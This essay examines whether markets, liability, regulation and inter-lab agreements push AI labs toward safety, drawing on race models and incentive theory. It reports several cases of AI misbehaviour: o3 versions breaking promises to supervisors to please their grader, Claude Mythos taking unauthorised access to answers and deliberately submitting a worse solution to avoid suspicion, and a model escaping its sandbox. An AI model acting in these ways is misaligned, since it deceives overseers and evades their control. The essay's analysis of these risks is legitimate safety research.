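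It is uncertain how much reliability work overlaps with safety work. A monitor that satisfies customers may catch an agent's accidental errors but miss actions the agent deliberately hides. Customers would have little reason to pay for a monitor that catches hidden misbehaviour until that misbehaviour started to cost them money.

Sales to regulated industries could also help. A bank or hospital answers to a regulator for harm to its depositors or patients, so it has a financial reason to demand a model that protects them. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care, who pushed it towards Claude, may have been responding partly to this pressure. If so, regulation had already turned some harm to outsiders into a cost for these buyers. But a bank's regulator is unlikely to ask whether the bank's AI supplier could lose control of a future model.

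Consumers sometimes reward a lab for taking a stand. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the company resisted the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But the app is free to download, and the dispute also gave Anthropic a lot of publicity.

Rival labs have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, which could mean the race to the top is working. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the labs also faced the same regulatory pressure, so they might have converged without Anthropic's example. Dubach thinks the most likely scenario is that safety remains a constraint on how Anthropic competes.

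### When do markets reward careful development?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the conditions under which profit alone would make an AI company careful. The company has to know how safe its product is. Buyers have to know too, either before release or from watching what goes wrong, and they have to prefer safer products enough to change what they buy. The company must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough to value its reputation.

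Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that AI met these conditions. Buyers can't inspect a complex model, and waiting for failures is a poor way to learn how safe it is if an early failure could be catastrophic. Labs may also misjudge their own models, and an overconfident lab will spend too little on safety even if customers would reward it for spending more.

Harm to outsiders is a separate problem, because a market can neglect it even when everyone is well informed. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger both drivers and pedestrians, so drivers' demand for their own safety protects pedestrians too. Buyers' demand is less likely to protect outsiders from facial recognition, because the buyer may be the person who misuses it. Microsoft called for regulation that would require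 companies to invest in reducing the technology's risks.

Competition can weaken the incentives that remain. If being first is valuable, a lab has a reason to move money from safety to speed, and its rivals then have a reason to follow. Drug companies also gain from being early, but regulation and liability stop them from cutting safety very far. Askell and colleagues conclude that AI companies need similar limits, or agreements among themselves. But they concede that being first may not matter much, since later companies can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes.

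Being first seems to bring AI labs large but short-lived rewards. Billions of dollars can move to a new model within a month of its release, but followers catch up within months, so labs repeatedly have a reason to hurry.

The paper treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which it presents as a worst case. Employees and founders often care about harm to others, and that pushes almost entirely towards caution. The paper also warns that treating companies as purely profit-driven can make them more so.

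### A race in which rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

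Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

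*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

Real labs know quite a lot about each other from public tests. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead *Δ* over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader lowers its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to overtake, which happens at *s* = *Δ*/*e*. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. In this model, the convergence that is supposed to create a reliability premium also makes disaster more likely.

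The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are public, calculated from the paper's formula. A higher *μ* means skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| Setting | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 | 23% | 45% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The model has no customers, but we can add a premium to the version in which nobody knows anyone's capability. Suppose customers pay each team *b* times its safety level, whether or not it wins. Each team then settles on a safety level of *s* = (1/*n* + *b*)*μ*/*e*. With five teams, *μ* and *e* at 1, and *b* at 0.1, safety rises from 0.2 to 0.3, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 70%. This works only if customers pay for precautions that prevent the disaster, and *b* is zero if they pay for something else, such as accurate invoices.

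A reader in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that teams need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. This is a good objection when applied to the reliability customers want, because an agent that ignores instructions is hard to sell, but it is weaker for dangers that appear only once an AI is very powerful. The paper also models a race with one winner and one finish line, whereas real labs release a new AI model every couple of months and can learn from smaller failures along the way.

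Some of the labs' behaviour fits the model. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, complained when he left in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic softened the central commitment of its safety framework in February 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that one lab's pledges wouldn't survive if its rivals had none. A race to the top should have led the rivals to adopt stricter pledges instead.

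But OpenAI also slowed down. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. A lab that cared only about winning would probably not have done that. There is no sign that Anthropic slowed down to match. AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an independent analysis, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

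### Less money, and a reason to spend it elsewhere

Labs fund safety research partly from the revenue left after paying to run their models. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of tokens that cost $4 billion to run, leaving $6 billion for research and everything else. If prices fall by 30% and it sells the same number of tokens, it has $3 billion left. A price war like that of 2026 can therefore cut a lab's research money by a much larger percentage than its revenue. Investors can make up the difference, but they may prefer to fund the next model. A reliability premium would help by raising the price again.

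That extra money might still not fund the safety work that matters most to outsiders. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they may drill students for the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If a factory pays workers per item, they may make more items of lower quality or wear out the machines.

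In their theory, the employer rewards the worker according to imperfect measures of each task, and the worker divides limited attention between tasks. When one task pays more, the worker gives up more by attending to the others. So the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the employer's incentives for competing tasks should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, even if the employer could measure part of the work accurately.

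A lab is in a similar position if it has a limited number of senior researchers and computers. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers, with 50 working on accuracy and 50 on loss of control. If customers start paying more for accuracy, the lab may move 20 people from loss of control to accuracy. It may also use the money to hire 40 more. If 20 of the new hires work on loss of control, the premium has done no harm, and if more do, it has helped. The theory applies less strictly to a lab than to a teacher because a lab can hire more people, though it can't quickly replace its most experienced ones.

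Schools can choose weaker incentives to protect the parts of education that tests miss. AI buyers have no such reason to offer labs weaker incentives. A bank, for example, gains from accurate work and loses almost nothing if the lab neglects a risk that everyone shares.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest a remedy, giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. A lab could do something similar by giving its research on severe risks a separate staff and a fixed budget of computing power. Customers wouldn't pay for that directly, so the arrangement would depend on the lab's leaders or on the law.

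### Models that learn to please their grader

The same problem can arise inside a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when an automated grader scores its results highly. Developers want the model to learn to do the tasks well, but it may learn to do whatever seems likely to score highly.

In July 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published a test for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders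 preferred finishing the task.

The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers on average, though the strength of the trend varied. In another experiment, the grader's supposed wishes changed the behaviour of an OpenAI open-weight model by 33 points, and that of a version trained in how to cheat on tests by 86.

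None of this involved customers or prices, and o3's intermediate versions were never for sale. But labs that earn more from measured reliability have a reason to train harder for whatever scores well. Højmark and colleagues expect more of this training to make models more likely to seek their grader's approval, because that strategy works on many different tasks. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that does this behaves like a well-intentioned one, so buyers who rely on test scores would pay the same premium for either.

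The paper also cites a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the answers to a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Customers who can see the final result of a job, such as whether a payment arrived, are better protected against this than customers who rely on a test.

### Can a more dependable agent do more harm?

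Buyers give dependable agents more work and check them less. Suppose an agent makes a severe mistake in 1 of every 10,000 jobs. A company gives it 1,000 jobs a year and catches 90% of severe mistakes, so one gets through every 100 years on average. A better agent makes half as many severe mistakes per job, but the company stops checking and gives it 10,000 jobs a year, so one gets through every two years.

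To keep the risk the same, the new agent would have to be 100 times less likely than the old one to make a severe mistake on each job. The company may still benefit even if the agent falls short of that, because it gets ten times as much work done and saves the cost of checking. But it will consider only its own losses, so if most of the damage falls on outsiders, it will hand over more work to the agent than is best for society as a whole.

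Askell and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. As systems become more capable, people rely on them in more areas, including ones where failures do more damage, so the chance of a catastrophe may rise even if each system is better than the last.

An agent that seeks approval makes this worse. Its record is best while people are checking, and they stop checking because of that record. Højmark and colleagues expect such models to fail mainly where oversight is missing or weak. A buyer who pays for a good record and then removes the checks may therefore lose the good behaviour they paid for.

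### Could the law make labs pay for outside harm?

Liability makes a lab pay for harm whether or not its customers care. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

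Those harms mostly fall on users. California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns the break-in at Hugging Face, so it comes closer to making a lab pay for harm to outsiders. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If California wins, other labs will have a stronger reason to contain their agents during tests. No customer seems to have paid for that containment.

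Liability works less well for the largest harms because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a lab has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, or an expected $1 billion a year. If the lab can pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected cost is $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Askell and colleagues add that some harms, such as a loss of trust in online information, are too spread out to blame on one company, and that future generations can't sue.

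Compulsory testing before release would act earlier. Suppose a model will earn $500 million a month and failing a test would delay it by two months. Extra safety work that cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 20% would save the lab $300 million on average. The lab would gain even if no buyer knew about the work, and its rivals would face the same test. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

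But regulators would need good tests. If labs train models to pass a flawed government test, they repeat the problem that Højmark and colleagues found. Askell and colleagues also warn that national rules may encourage AI companies to move abroad, and that regulators who can't judge a system's risks may be too strict or too lenient.

Procurement rules, which set conditions for selling to a government, need less new law. A government could buy only from labs that protect outsiders. If a $1 billion contract leaves a lab with $400 million after running costs, the lab would accept a condition that costs it $100 million. A lab that has built a safeguard can often use it for all its customers at little extra cost. But the lab can also sell governments a special version, and governments sometimes want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

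### Would agreed limits work better?

Labs could also agree not to go beyond a certain level of capability until they can do so safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such an agreement lets teams avoid the dangerous outcome, because a team that takes precautions no longer falls behind.

OpenAI's leaders gradually came round to this idea. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had once argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be risky and difficult. In September 2026, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes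 relative to people.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that cautious labs would fall behind without such limits, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". This suggests that buyers don't pay enough for safety to cover its cost.

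OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring model capabilities by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied a week later, on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. He also thinks it is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

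Kaplan's last objection is an example of the multitask problem, because limiting one kind of progress shifts effort to another. This is a particular concern here because o3 learned to side with its grader during reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity alone might therefore slow one source of risk and add to another. Kaplan notes that Pachocki had proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, which would reduce the problem.

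Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between labs more likely:

- the labs trust each other;
- they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a lab loses little if it cooperates and others don't;
- a lab gains little by cheating;
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The break-ins of 2026 probably made labs more aware of what they would all lose. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. A lab that kept to the limit could therefore still lose a lot to one that cheated. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* also predicts that getting every frontier developer to agree will be hard.

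Outside inspectors would make cheating harder. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But competition also limits what inspectors can publish. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on its research, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Inspectors could see such evidence in private, but rival labs would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing that evidence.

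An agreed limit could also affect the reliability premium. If every leading lab had to stop at the same level of capability, their models would become more alike, and labs would have to compete more on price and reliability. Customers might then care more about which model made fewer mistakes. They would still have little reason to pay labs to keep to the limit, so the labs or their governments would have to enforce it.
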